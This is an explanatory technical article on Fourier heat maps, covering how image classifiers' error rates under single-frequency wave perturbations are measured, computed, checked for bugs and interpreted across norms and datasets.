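# Fourier heat maps: measuring how sensitive an image classifier is to each spatial frequency

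## What a Fourier heat map measures

A Fourier heat map is a grid of numbers that shows how often an image classifier makes mistakes when wave patterns, which look like stripes, are added to its input images. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "frog" or "truck". Each cell of the grid gives the classifier's error rate over many test images for stripes of one width and direction. Two groups introduced the method within a year of each other: Tsuzuku and Sato, in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), and Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019).

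### Images as sums of waves

A digital image is a grid of pixel values, here on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three such grids, or channels, for red, green and blue. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, are 32 × 32 pixels, so each one has 3,072 values. Classifiers usually take images from ImageNet, a much larger dataset, at 224 × 224 pixels.

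Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness rises and falls across an image. A sky that shades slowly from pale to dark has a low spatial frequency, and the weave of a cloth has a high one. Frequency can be measured in cycles per image, which is the number of light-dark repeats across the whole width, or in cycles per pixel, which is that number divided by the width in pixels. Eight cycles across 32 pixels is a quarter of a cycle per pixel, or one repeat every four pixels. The highest useful frequency is half a cycle per pixel, because a full cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one.

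The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For an image X of N × N pixels, the value at row m and column n is

X(m,n) = Σ F(i,j) · exp(2π√−1 · (i·m + j·n)/N)

where the sum runs over all N² pairs (i,j). Each pair picks out one wave, with i cycles down the image and j cycles across it. The coefficient F(i,j) gives that wave's strength and position, and comes from the pixels by the reverse operation:

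F(i,j) = (1/N²) · Σ X(m,n) · exp(−2π√−1 · (i·m + j·n)/N)

The University of Edinburgh's online image-processing reference page *Fourier Transform* notes that there are exactly as many frequencies as pixels, so the waves describe the image completely. The waves are also orthogonal, so multiplying the image by one wave and summing over the pixels isolates that wave's coefficient and cancels all the others. MIT's lecture notes *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025) derive the second formula from this property. Orthogonality is also why it makes sense to test frequencies one at a time.

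Each coefficient is a complex number with a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Sliding an image sideways changes the phases but not the magnitudes. Phase still matters to how an image looks. The University of Edinburgh page includes a photograph rebuilt from its magnitudes without the phases, and it is unrecognisable. In ordinary photographs, magnitudes are largest at low frequencies and shrink towards high ones.

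Pixel values are real numbers, but exp(√−1·θ) equals cos θ + √−1·sin θ, which has an imaginary part. Adding a second wave with the opposite sign in its exponent cancels that part, because exp(√−1·θ) + exp(−√−1·θ) = 2 cos θ. A real wave therefore occupies two positions in the spectrum, (i,j) and (−i,−j), which mirror each other through the point of zero frequency. In MIT's example, (3,−4) and (−3,4) describe the same pattern of slanted stripes. A few patterns occupy only one position, such as a flat shade of grey, at (0,0), or stripes that alternate at every pixel. A 32 × 32 spectrum therefore has 1,024 positions but only 514 distinct real frequencies.

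### From a wave to a cell

Comparing frequencies fairly requires waves of equal size, which is commonly measured in two ways. The ℓ2 norm of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. On one 32 × 32 channel, a wave with an ℓ2 norm of 4 has an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.18. A change with the same ℓ2 norm but confined to a small patch would alter the pixels there much more.

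A basis image, written U(i,j), is a real-valued wave pattern with one spatial frequency, scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1. Yin and colleagues perturb a test image X with it as follows:

perturbed image = X + r · v · U(i,j)

Here v is the perturbation norm, which sets the size of the wave. The random sign r is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a negative sign swaps crests and troughs. Colour images get a separate perturbation in each channel. Cell (i,j) of the heat map shows the classifier's error rate over many images perturbed this way.

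Tsuzuku and Sato used a different score for each cell, the fool ratio, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes when the wave is added, whether or not the original prediction was correct. They also limited the wave's size by its ℓ∞ norm, for instance to 10/255 on CIFAR-10. Numbers from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### How to read a map

In a map with zero frequency at the centre, a cell's distance from the centre shows how fine the pattern is, and its direction from the centre shows the direction in which brightness changes. For example, vertical stripes two pixels wide change in brightness only from left to right, so their two mirrored cells lie on the horizontal line through the centre. The stripes repeat every four pixels, which gives them half the maximum frequency, so the cells sit halfway to the edge. Slanted stripes occupy cells off the two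 axes. Since mirrored cells share a frequency, a map should look nearly the same after half a turn, apart from chance variation and any difference in phase.

The value in a cell is meaningful only relative to a baseline. For an error rate, the baseline is the clean error, the classifier's error rate on unperturbed test images. For a fool ratio, it is zero. The clean error matters when comparing classifiers. Yin and colleagues had one CIFAR-10 network with a clean error of about 4% and another with about 13%. A cell at 13% would mean that the perturbation did no net harm to the second network but more than tripled the first network's error rate. For comparison, random guessing among ten equally common classes gives an error rate of 90%.

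Yin and colleagues plot low frequencies at the centre and high ones at the edge, while Tsuzuku and Sato plot high frequencies at the centre. A reader who mixes up the two conventions will mistake a weakness against fine stripes for a weakness against slow shading. The conventions differ because the raw grid from the Fourier transform has low frequencies at all four corners and the highest in the middle. Its frequencies are numbered from 0 to N−1 starting in a corner, and number N−1 is the same wave as −1, which is a slow one. Plotting low frequencies at the centre therefore takes an extra step that shifts them there. This shift is the usual practice in image processing and also appears in recent frequency analyses such as *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), which plots the spectra of harmful perturbations rather than error rates.

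Colour and cropping can mislead too. White marks a high fool ratio in Tsuzuku and Sato's maps, while blue marks a low error rate in those of Yin and colleagues, so readers need the scale to interpret bright and dark areas. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues mostly show only the central 63 × 63 cells out of 224 × 224, so the edge of the map is at 31 cycles per image, well short of the maximum of 112.

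### Robustness, training and inductive bias

A classifier is robust if its answers stay right when its input changes in ways that should not matter. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) distinguish average-case robustness, which is accuracy over a range of alterations not tailored to the classifier, such as fog, blur or sensor noise, from worst-case robustness, which is accuracy against the most damaging small change an adversary can find. To measure average-case robustness, they built test sets of altered images called corruption benchmarks. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and CIFAR-10-C is its counterpart for small images.

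A classifier that rarely errs on random noise can still err on a much smaller change chosen by an adversary. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) consider a linear classifier on images the size of CIFAR-10's. If it errs on 1% of random noise patterns with a typical ℓ2 norm of 5.54, geometry implies that some change with a norm of only 0.23 also causes an error. An adversary can choose the direction of the nearest error, while random noise almost never points that way.

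A Fourier heat map mostly measures average-case robustness, because the experimenter chooses each wave without looking at the image and averages the results over many images. Using the wave from the map's highest cell is an attack, but a restricted one, since it allows only single waves and applies the same frequency to every image. Low values across the whole map therefore don't prove that the classifier is robust in the worst case.

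Much of the research compares networks that differ only in their training. Natural training uses no added noise or adversarial examples. Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to every pixel of the training images; Yin and colleagues picked a new noise strength at random for each training step, up to a set maximum. Adversarial training changes each training image to raise the network's loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) as much as possible within a norm limit on the change, then trains on the changed image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes this procedure.

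Training data alone don't determine what a network learns, because many rules fit the same examples. Inductive bias is the preference for some of those rules over others that comes from the architecture and the training procedure. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces an early version of the idea to Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations other than consistency with the training examples. The standard example in Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. That design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Wilson notes that a bias can also be soft, favouring some solutions without ruling out any.

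### Where the method came from

In a September 2018 paper, Tsuzuku and Sato looked for universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that change a network's predictions on a large share of all images. Researchers could already produce them by adjusting a pattern step by step until it fooled enough images, but this revealed little about what the patterns had in common. Tsuzuku and Sato reasoned from the structure of convolution. If the borders of an image wrap around, a convolutional layer does not mix frequencies, and a stack of such layers with nothing nonlinear between them reacts most strongly to a single wave. Real networks do have nonlinear steps, so the argument only suggested that single waves were worth testing. Tsuzuku and Sato used the heat map to test them, which reduced the search from tens of thousands of pixel values to two whole numbers, i and j, and required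 only the network's predicted labels.

Yin and colleagues arrived at the same kind of picture in June 2019 while studying a different problem. Ford and colleagues had found that Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both improve average accuracy on corruption benchmarks but reduce accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images. On the most severe contrast corruption of CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training cut accuracy from about 86% to 55%. Yin and colleagues suspected that differences in spatial frequency explained this. Random pixel noise spreads evenly over the spectrum and so has far more high-frequency content than a photograph does, whereas fog and contrast changes act mostly on low frequencies. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail must rely more on gradual changes in brightness, which fog disturbs. Yin and colleagues could test this idea directly by comparing heat maps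 of networks trained in different ways.

*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) applies Fourier heat maps to pruned networks, which have had most of their connections removed to save computation. For each cell, it reports the percentage by which pruning raises the error rate.

A high value in a cell means only that this classifier often misclassifies these test images when a wave of that frequency, size and phase is added to them. Both founding papers used the maps for broader purposes. Yin and colleagues hoped to explain how classifiers behave under fog and blur, which are not single waves, and Tsuzuku and Sato drew a conclusion about the inductive bias of convolutional networks as a class. How much a reader can conclude from a bright or dark cell depends on the choices behind the map, from the size of the wave to the dataset, and on whether other ways of measuring frequency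 sensitivity give similar results.

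## How to make a Fourier heat map, step by step

Making a Fourier heat map takes a trained classifier, a set of labelled test images and a choice of perturbation norm v. The procedure does not change the classifier. It needs only the predicted classes, so it also works without access to the classifier's internals.

### The procedure

For images of d1 × d2 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the steps are:

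1. Pick a frequency (i,j).
2. Build the wave by computing cos(2π(i·m/d1 + j·n/d2) + φ) for every row m and column n, where φ is a fixed phase.
3. Scale the wave to unit norm by dividing it by the square root of its summed squares. The result is the basis image U(i,j).
4. Take a test image, draw a random sign r for each colour channel, and add r · v · U(i,j) to that channel.
5. Clip the result to the valid range, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
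6. Classify the altered image and note whether the predicted class is wrong.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for all the test images. The share of wrong predictions is the value of cell (i,j).
8. Copy that value into the mirrored cell (−i,−j) and go on to the next frequency.

In pseudocode:

```
for each frequency (i, j), taking one from each mirrored pair:
    U[m, n] = cos(2π(i·m/d1 + j·n/d2) + φ)   for all m, n
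    U = U / sqrt(sum of U[m, n]²)
    errors = 0
    for each test image X with correct class y:
        for each colour channel c:
            r = +1 or −1, with equal chance
            Z[c] = clip(X[c] + r·v·U, 0, 1)
        if classify(Z) ≠ y:
            errors = errors + 1
    map[i, j] = map[−i, −j] = errors / number of images
```

For most frequencies the scaling in step 3 has a simple closed form:

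U(i,j)[m,n] = √(2/(d1·d2)) · cos(2π(i·m/d1 + j·n/d2) + φ)

The amplitude follows from the identity cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2. The cos 2θ terms add up to zero over the whole grid, so the squares of the cosine sum to d1·d2/2, and multiplying the cosine by √(2/(d1·d2)) brings that sum to 1. On a 32 × 32 image the amplitude is about 0.044. With φ = 0, the wave (0,8) repeats the pattern 0.044, 0, −0.044, 0 along each row. At v = 4 and with a positive sign, four neighbouring mid-grey pixels of 0.5 become about 0.68, 0.5, 0.32 and 0.5. A pixel of 0.9 on a crest would reach 1.08, so it is clipped to 1. Clipping therefore makes the norm of the wave that reaches the classifier slightly smaller than v, most of all in very dark or bright images.

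The closed form fails for frequencies that are their own mirror image. On a grid with even sides, these are (0,0), (d1/2,0), (0,d2/2) and (d1/2,d2/2). With φ = 0, the cosine equals +1 or −1 at every pixel, so the squares add up to d1·d2 rather than half of it, and the right amplitude is 1/√(d1·d2), or 0.031 for a 32 × 32 image. A program that uses the general formula everywhere makes these four waves 41% too large, and their cells may look worse than they should. Dividing by the computed norm, as in step 3, avoids the problem except at φ = π/2, where the four waves are zero at every pixel.

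Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, also write the wave as a cosine. They point out that this is equivalent to Yin and colleagues' definition, in which the Fourier transform of U(i,j) has at most two nonzero entries, in mirrored positions. A programmer can therefore also make the wave by filling in two mirrored entries of an all-zero spectrum and running the inverse transform. Tsuzuku and Sato did the equivalent by adding two mirrored complex waves.

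### Wave counts and cost

Since mirrored cells share a wave, an N × N grid has (N² + 4)/2 distinct waves if N is even. If N is odd, it has (N² + 1)/2, because only one frequency, (0,0), is its own mirror image. That gives 514 waves for CIFAR-10 images and 25,090 for 224 × 224 ImageNet images. Soklaski and colleagues quote an upper bound of d1 × (⌊d2/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For a 32 × 32 grid, the bound is 544. It counts every cell in 17 of the 32 columns, including the two columns that mirror onto themselves, which contain 30 repeats.

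The number of classifications is the number of waves times the number of images:

| Map | Distinct waves | Test images | Classifications | Time at 1,000 images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sample of the test set | 514 | 1,000 | 514,000 | 9 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, whole test set | 514 | 10,000 | 5.1 million | 1.4 hours |
| ImageNet, central 63 × 63 cells | 1,985 | 50,000 | 99 million | 28 hours |
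| ImageNet, all 224 × 224 cells | 25,090 | 50,000 | 1.25 billion | 15 days |

Yin and colleagues used 1,000 random test images for their CIFAR-10 maps and the entire validation set for their main ImageNet maps. Soklaski and colleagues tested every wave on the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

Restricting an ImageNet map to the central 63 × 63 window cuts the number of classifications by a factor of about 13. Using only 1,000 images reduces it further, to about two million, which is fewer than the full CIFAR-10 map needs. However, the window leaves out part of the spectrum, and the smaller sample makes every cell noisier.

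Another option is to test every second row and column of the grid and interpolate the rest. For a 224 × 224 map this leaves 6,274 waves, a quarter of the total. It works only if neighbouring frequencies have similar effects, and Tsuzuku and Sato give some evidence that they do. They trained single convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave on a 32 × 32 grid, then measured the response to all the others. The layers also responded strongly to nearby frequencies, because a 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights per input channel, too few for its response to change sharply between neighbouring frequencies. A whole network has many layers and nonlinear steps, so it could still have a narrow peak that a coarse grid misses. A sensible compromise is to run the coarse grid first, then test every cell around the bright areas and steep edges.

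A random subset of frequencies is of limited use because most cells lie far from the centre, so most of the sample will be fine patterns. On a 32 × 32 grid, only 81 of the 1,024 cells have both i and j between −4 and 4. Soklaski and colleagues had the same problem when they used random waves to alter training images. They solved it by choosing the distance from the centre uniformly at random, instead of choosing cells that way. For the same reason, an average over a whole map mainly reflects high frequencies.

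If the aim is only to find the most damaging wave, a full map is unnecessary. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest Bayesian optimisation, a search method that estimates the scores at untested frequencies from those already tested and uses the estimates to choose which frequency to test next. This takes fewer queries than a full map but leaves most frequencies untested.

### Sampling error

Each cell shows an error rate estimated from a finite number of images. If the true error rate is p and the estimate uses n randomly chosen images, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) is √(p(1−p)/n). With 1,000 images and an error rate of 50%, it is about 1.6 percentage points, so roughly 95% of such cells will fall within 3.1 points of the true value. At the same error rate, the standard error is 0.5 points with 10,000 images and 4.4 points with a batch of 128. Small colour differences between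 neighbouring cells are therefore often due to chance in a map made from few images.

The noise also depends on whether all cells use the same images. Tsuzuku and Sato drew a new random batch for each frequency, which makes chance deviations independent between cells and gives the map a speckled look. Using the same images throughout makes cells easier to compare, because a hard image raises the error rate in all of them. If two cells both have an error rate of 50% and their waves give different outcomes on 10% of 1,000 shared images, the standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point, compared with 2.2 for separate samples of the same size. However, an unusually hard shared sample raises the error rate across the whole map. Two classifiers are best compared using the same images and the same random signs.

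Averaging cells also reduces noise. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* summarizes its maps of pruned networks with two averages, one for the low band (cells with |i| + |j| ≤ 8) and one for the high band (the rest). Removing 90% of the weights with an existing method, Hessian-Aware Pruning, raised the error rate by an average of 10.5% in the low band and 3.5% in the high band, relative to the unpruned network. If the error rate were 50%, a relative rise of 3.5% would be less than two percentage points, which would be hard to tell from chance in a single cell with 1,000 images.

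None of these figures account for variation between training runs. Two networks with the same architecture and training data differ if they start from different random weights, and testing more images does not remove that difference. Soklaski and colleagues trained four networks for each training method and reported the average.

The brightest cell's measured error rate is usually too high, because the highest of several hundred noisy estimates is usually one that chance has pushed upwards. If all 514 cells of a CIFAR-10 map had a true error rate of exactly 50%, and each were measured on its own sample of 1,000 images, the highest cell would on average show about 55%. With samples of 128, it would show about 63%. Choosing the cell with one set of images and measuring its error rate on another avoids this bias.

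Tsuzuku and Sato's results show a drop consistent with this effect. In their maps, the worst frequencies for two convolutional networks, a Wide ResNet and a VGG, had fool ratios near 90% on CIFAR-10 and near 99% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When they evaluated the selected frequencies as attacks, the fool ratios were 82.3% and 72.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% and 95.8% on CIFAR-100. Tsuzuku and Sato do not discuss the gap. Selection probably explains part of it, but with batches of 128, selection alone is unlikely to cause a fall from near 90% to 72.2%.

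With a large test set, picking the highest error rate across frequencies inflates the maximum only slightly. Soklaski and colleagues tested ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with waves of norm 1 and found a mean error rate of 24% over all frequencies and a maximum of 83%. With 10,000 images, this selection could account for only about one percentage point of that maximum.

### Checks that expose mistakes

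A faulty program can produce a plausible-looking map, so it helps to test the basis images before running any classifier. Each should have a norm of 1 and a Fourier transform that is non-zero only at the intended position and its mirror. A 3 × 3 grid is small enough to check by hand, and the rAI-toolbox documentation page for *rai_toolbox.augmentations.fourier.generate_fourier_bases* shows the correct result for that size. The nine positions need only five basis images because four of the images occupy two positions each. The fifth is a flat image with the value 1/3 everywhere.

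Next, to check for bugs, the experimenter can evaluate mirrored cells separately instead of copying one into the other. With φ = 0 the two waves are identical, so the cells must match exactly if they use the same images and signs. With new images or signs, they should agree within sampling error. For 1,000 images and an error rate of 50%, about one pair in 20 (25 of the 510 pairs on a 32 × 32 grid) will differ by more than 4.4 percentage points by chance. Many more than that, or a clear pattern in the differences, suggests a bug. With another phase, the mirrored wave is a shifted copy, so the cells can also differ because the classifier is sensitive to phase.

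A common indexing mistake is to find mirrored positions by rotating the array by half a turn. With zero frequency at the centre, the rows of a 32 × 32 map run from −16 to 15, so the rotation puts row −16 where row 15 belongs, and every value lands one cell away from its true mirror. Row −16 should map to itself.

The mirror test cannot detect swapped rows and columns, because the swapped map is just as symmetrical. Looking at a few perturbed images can reveal the swap, since a wave with i = 0 should produce vertical stripes and its cell should lie on the horizontal line through the centre.

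Setting v = 0 should make every cell exactly equal the clean error if the images are the same. If it doesn't, the images may be preprocessed differently for the two measurements, or the network may still be in training mode, in which some networks switch off random units. If the map stays at the clean error even with a large v, the cause is often that pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, which makes a wave with a height of 0.18 far too faint to matter.

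Finally, random noise of the same norm serves as a control to check whether single waves do more damage than an arbitrary change of equal size. To make it, draw a value for every pixel of a channel from a normal distribution, divide the values by their norm and multiply by v. Each channel needs its own noise of norm v, because the wave also has norm v in each channel. Over three channels, the total norm is √3 · v, or about 6.9 for v = 4.

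Tsuzuku and Sato ran such a control with equal ℓ∞ norms. On CIFAR-10, random noise changed the Wide ResNet's predictions on 8.1% of images, compared with 82.3% for the selected wave. For a DenseNet, another convolutional network, the figures were 5.4% and 50.7%. The wave's ℓ2 norm is still about 22% larger if the noise takes all values in the permitted range equally often, but that is too small to explain a tenfold difference. They also tried raising one pixel at a time to its maximum value, which changed almost no predictions.

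### Maps of the layers inside a network

A variant of the method measures how much a wave changes the output of a layer inside the network, rather than the final answer. Yin and colleagues define the value of cell (i,j) for layer h as

Z_h(i,j) = (1/n) · Σ ‖z_h(X) − z_h(X + r · v · U(i,j))‖

where z_h(X) is the list of numbers that layer h produces for image X, the double bars stand for the ℓ2 norm, and the sum runs over n images. The experimenter runs each image through the network with and without the wave, subtracts the two outputs, takes the norm of the difference and averages it. This requires access to the network's internals but no labels. Yin and colleagues made such maps for a Wide ResNet at five points: after the first convolutional layer, after each of the three main blocks, and at the logits, the class scores from which the network picks the highest.

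The first layer can also be used to check the program. If it is a convolution with no nonlinear step, and clipping is off, the image cancels out in the subtraction, so the change in the layer's output equals its response to the wave alone. One image then gives the same map as a thousand, apart from the effect of the random signs in the colour channels, and doubling v doubles every cell.

Heat maps of later layers are harder to interpret. The size of a layer's output is partly arbitrary. In many networks, multiplying a layer's output by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would leave every prediction unchanged but make the values in that layer's heat map ten times larger. Layer maps are therefore better for comparing frequencies within one layer than for comparing the amount of change between layers or networks. A large change in a layer's output also may not affect the predicted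 class. For example, if a wave raises all the logits equally, the logit map shows a change but the predicted class stays the same.

*Frequency Analysis of Neural Network*, an undated University of Twente poster by Shunxin Wang, includes maps for the last convolutional layer in each of the four blocks of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Wang mentions cosine similarity as a possible score, which avoids the problem of arbitrary scale because it compares the direction of two outputs and ignores their length. But Wang concludes that maps of intermediate layers do not give good enough information to interpret how a network reacts to different frequencies.

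### Available software

Yin and colleagues released part of their code in the frequency_analysis folder of Google Research's public repository. The documentation, which GitVerse's *Generate Fourier heat maps of image classification models* reproduces, describes one main function. It returns a map of any score the user supplies, such as accuracy or loss, along with the score on clean images for the v = 0 check. Subtracting accuracy from 1 gives the error rate. The function averages scores over batches, so a batch size that divides the number of images evenly is safest.

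This is also the only one of the three programs whose documentation covers layer maps. Its relative_scale option divides each layer's map by the map's largest value, which makes the patterns in different layers easier to compare but discards the actual size of the change. One drawback is that the code uses the older session-based interface of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Another is that it takes all the basis images as a single array, which has about a million numbers for 32 × 32 images but 2.5 billion for 224 × 224 images, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each.

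Ecosyste.ms' index page *FourierHeatmap*, which reproduces the program's instructions, describes an unofficial version for the PyTorch library. Its developer last updated it in May 2024. For CIFAR-10, it produces a map of 31 × 31 cells, which covers frequencies from −15 to 15 but omits the finest stripes, at 16 cycles per image. Users can add their own datasets and networks.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's rAI-toolbox, which grew out of the work of Soklaski and colleagues, has a function that produces the distinct waves one at a time, so they don't all have to be held in memory. The toolbox's *Augmentations* overview page also lists a ready-made heat map function, `create_heatmaps`.

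| | Original TensorFlow code | Unofficial PyTorch version | rAI-toolbox wave generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave size | User sets the ℓ2 norm | ℓ2 norm, 4.0 by default | Always 1; user multiplies by v |
| Choice of frequencies | User can supply other waves | Option to ignore the edge | User can list positions |
| Random sign | Optional, with a fixed seed | No documented option | Left to the user |
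| Clipping | Optional upper and lower limits | No documented option | Left to the user |
| Phase | Through user-supplied waves | No documented option | Adjustable |
| Number of images | User supplies the images | Adjustable; all by default | Not applicable |
| Output | Arrays of numbers | Image file | Waves and their positions |

The original code suits users who want layer maps or control over clipping. The PyTorch version is the quickest way to get a standard map of a CIFAR-10 network. The rAI-toolbox generator is the most convenient for windows and coarse grids because it lets users generate only the waves they need. Maps from different programs are comparable only if the settings in the table match.

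## Choosing the size of the perturbation and the score

The value of each cell in a Fourier heat map depends on how strongly the classifier responds to that cell's wave and on how close the unperturbed images were to the decision boundary. A classifier simple enough to solve by hand shows how the two combine, and why a map can look flat, detailed or uniformly bright depending on the perturbation norm v.

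### What one cell measures

Take a linear classifier that sorts single-channel images into two classes, +1 and −1. It computes a score

s(X) = ⟨w,X⟩ + b

where w is a grid of weights, ⟨w,X⟩ means "multiply matching entries and add them up", and b is a constant. It picks class +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. For an image with correct class y, the margin is m = y · s(X). A positive margin means that the classifier is right, and a large one means that the score is far from changing sign.

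Adding the wave r · v · U changes the score by r · v · ⟨w,U⟩. A correctly classified image therefore becomes an error only if

v · |⟨w,U⟩| > m

and the random sign r moves the score the wrong way, which happens half the time. The wave can also repair an error, if the image was only just on the wrong side and the sign is favourable. Write a for v · |⟨w,U⟩| and F(t) for the share of test images whose margin is below t. One sign lowers a given image's margin by a and the other raises it by a, so, leaving clipping aside, the expected error rate is

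error = ½ · F(a) + ½ · F(−a)

At v = 0 the error rate equals F(0), the clean error. As v grows, F(a) approaches 1 and F(−a) approaches 0, so the error rate approaches one half. Each cell's value therefore depends on the distribution of margins at a distance set by v and the response |⟨w,U⟩|. The response also depends on the wave's phase.

As an example, suppose the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, which gives a clean error of 2.3%. Three waves with different responses then produce these error rates:

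| Norm v | Response 0.1 | Response 0.5 | Response 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 25.0% | 48.9% |
| 20 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

At v = 1, the weakest wave looks harmless. At v = 20, the two stronger waves look equally harmful, although one affects the score twice as much as the other.

The error rate levels off at a higher value when there are more classes. A very large wave swamps the image, so a linear classifier gives every image the same answer for a given sign of the wave. With ten equally common classes, that answer is wrong for 90% of images, and with ImageNet's thousand classes it is wrong for 99.9%.

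In the linear case, increasing v never changes which of two waves is more harmful, as long as correct decisions outnumber wrong ones at every distance from the decision boundary. But a real network's response to a wave need not grow in proportion to v, so the error curves for two frequencies can cross, and maps made with different values of v can rank frequencies differently.

### Converting norms into pixel changes

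An ℓ2 norm is hard to picture, but for most frequencies the closed form of the basis image converts it into the height of the wave in each channel:

A = v · √(2/(d1·d2))

The table applies this to the ℓ∞ limits of Tsuzuku and Sato and the ℓ2 norms of Yin and colleagues. The last column gives the amplitude on the scale of whole numbers from 0 to 255 that ordinary image files use for pixel values.

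| Dataset and published size | ℓ2 norm per channel | Amplitude (pixels from 0 to 1) | Amplitude in file steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 10/255 | 0.89 | 0.039 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 norm 4 | 4 | 0.177 | 45 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit 20/255 | 12.4 | 0.078 | 20 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 norm 15.7 | 15.7 | 0.099 | 25 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 norm 24 | 24 | 0.152 | 39 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 norm 40 | 40 | 0.253 | 64 |

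On CIFAR-10, the waves of Yin and colleagues are about 4.5 times as large as those of Tsuzuku and Sato, so a difference between the papers' CIFAR-10 maps may come from the size of the waves rather than the networks. On ImageNet, a wave with the standard norm of 15.7 is only about a quarter larger than one at the 20/255 limit.

The same norm also produces a weaker wave in a larger image. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image is seven times as wide as a CIFAR-10 image, so a wave of the same amplitude has seven times the norm. A norm of 4 on CIFAR-10 is therefore equivalent to 28 on ImageNet. The ImageNet norm of 15.7 gives a wave with a little more than half the amplitude of the CIFAR-10 wave.

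These figures assume that v applies to each colour channel separately. If it covered all three channels together, every amplitude would shrink by a factor of √3, to 0.102 (26 steps) for norm 4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.057 (15 steps) for norm 15.7 on ImageNet. Yin and colleagues don't say explicitly which they mean, but most of the evidence favours the per-channel reading. They define U(i,j) as a single-channel grid with norm 1 and perturb "every channel independently", and in a related experiment they scale filtered noise to a fixed norm in each channel. The documentation of their code, as reproduced on GitVerse, describes the setting only as "the l_2 norm of the Fourier-basis perturbations", but the function accepts user-made waves as an array with one height-by-width grid per frequency and no colour dimension, which also fits a norm per channel. Anyone publishing a map can avoid this ambiguity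 by giving the amplitude in pixel units next to the norm.

The random sign r also affects the size of the perturbation. If a program draws r uniformly between −1 and +1 instead of picking one of the two values, the wave is on average half as high, although the stated norm is unchanged.

### Why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits give different maps

It matters whether an experimenter holds a wave's peak or its ℓ2 norm constant, because the ratio between them varies on a pixel grid. The ratio is fixed for a smooth wave, but pixels don't always fall on the crests.

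A wave that repeats every four pixels is the clearest case. With v = 4 on a 32 × 32 grid and a phase of zero, it changes successive pixels by 0.177, 0, −0.177, 0. Shifted by half a pixel, it changes them by 0.125, −0.125, −0.125, 0.125. Both versions have the same ℓ2 norm, but the largest pixel change is 41% greater in the first. If both are instead scaled to the same ℓ∞ limit, the second has an ℓ2 norm 41% larger than the first.

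Stripes that alternate at every pixel also get a larger ℓ2 norm under an ℓ∞ limit, because every pixel has the maximum amplitude. This can change which frequency looks worse. Suppose a linear classifier has a response of 1.0 to an ordinary wave and 0.8 to alternating stripes. At an ℓ2 norm of 4, the wave changes the score by 4.0 and the stripes change it by 3.2. If both patterns instead have a peak of 0.177, the stripes have an ℓ2 norm of 5.66 and change the score by 4.5, more than the ordinary wave's 4.0. An ℓ∞ map will therefore tend to show isolated bright cells at a few frequencies, such as those at the corners and the midpoints of the edges.

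For a general map, the ℓ2 norm is better because it gives every frequency the same energy (the sum of squared pixel changes). An ℓ∞ limit makes sense for studying attacks, since researchers often limit how much an attacker may change any one pixel.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can also use that limit more fully by taking the sign of the wave, so that each pixel goes up or down by the maximum amount. Tsuzuku and Sato tried this on ImageNet networks. The result is a square wave, with hard-edged stripes in place of smooth ones. Its Fourier series is

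sign(cos θ) = (4/π) · (cos θ − ⅓ cos 3θ + ⅕ cos 5θ − …)

Replacing a wave with its sign, at the same peak amplitude, makes the component at the intended frequency 27% stronger and the ℓ2 norm 41% larger. About 19% of the energy goes into harmonics, which here are waves at odd multiples of the original frequency (3, 5, 7 and so on). On a pixel grid, harmonics above the maximum frequency reappear as lower ones. If a wave has 5 cycles across 32 pixels, its third harmonic has 15 cycles, but its fifth would have 25, which on this grid is the same pattern as 7. A map of signed waves therefore no longer tests one frequency per cell.

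The extra energy helped less than one might expect. The fool ratios below are for one fixed frequency, which Tsuzuku and Sato used for all four networks:

| Network | Plain wave, 10/255 | Signed wave, 10/255 | Plain wave, 20/255 | Signed wave, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 34.6% | 44.1% | 62.3% | 74.1% |
| DenseNet | 36.8% | 39.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| ResNet | 38.7% | 40.1% | 68.5% | 66.9% |
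| VGG | 49.7% | 53.3% | 76.3% | 79.0% |

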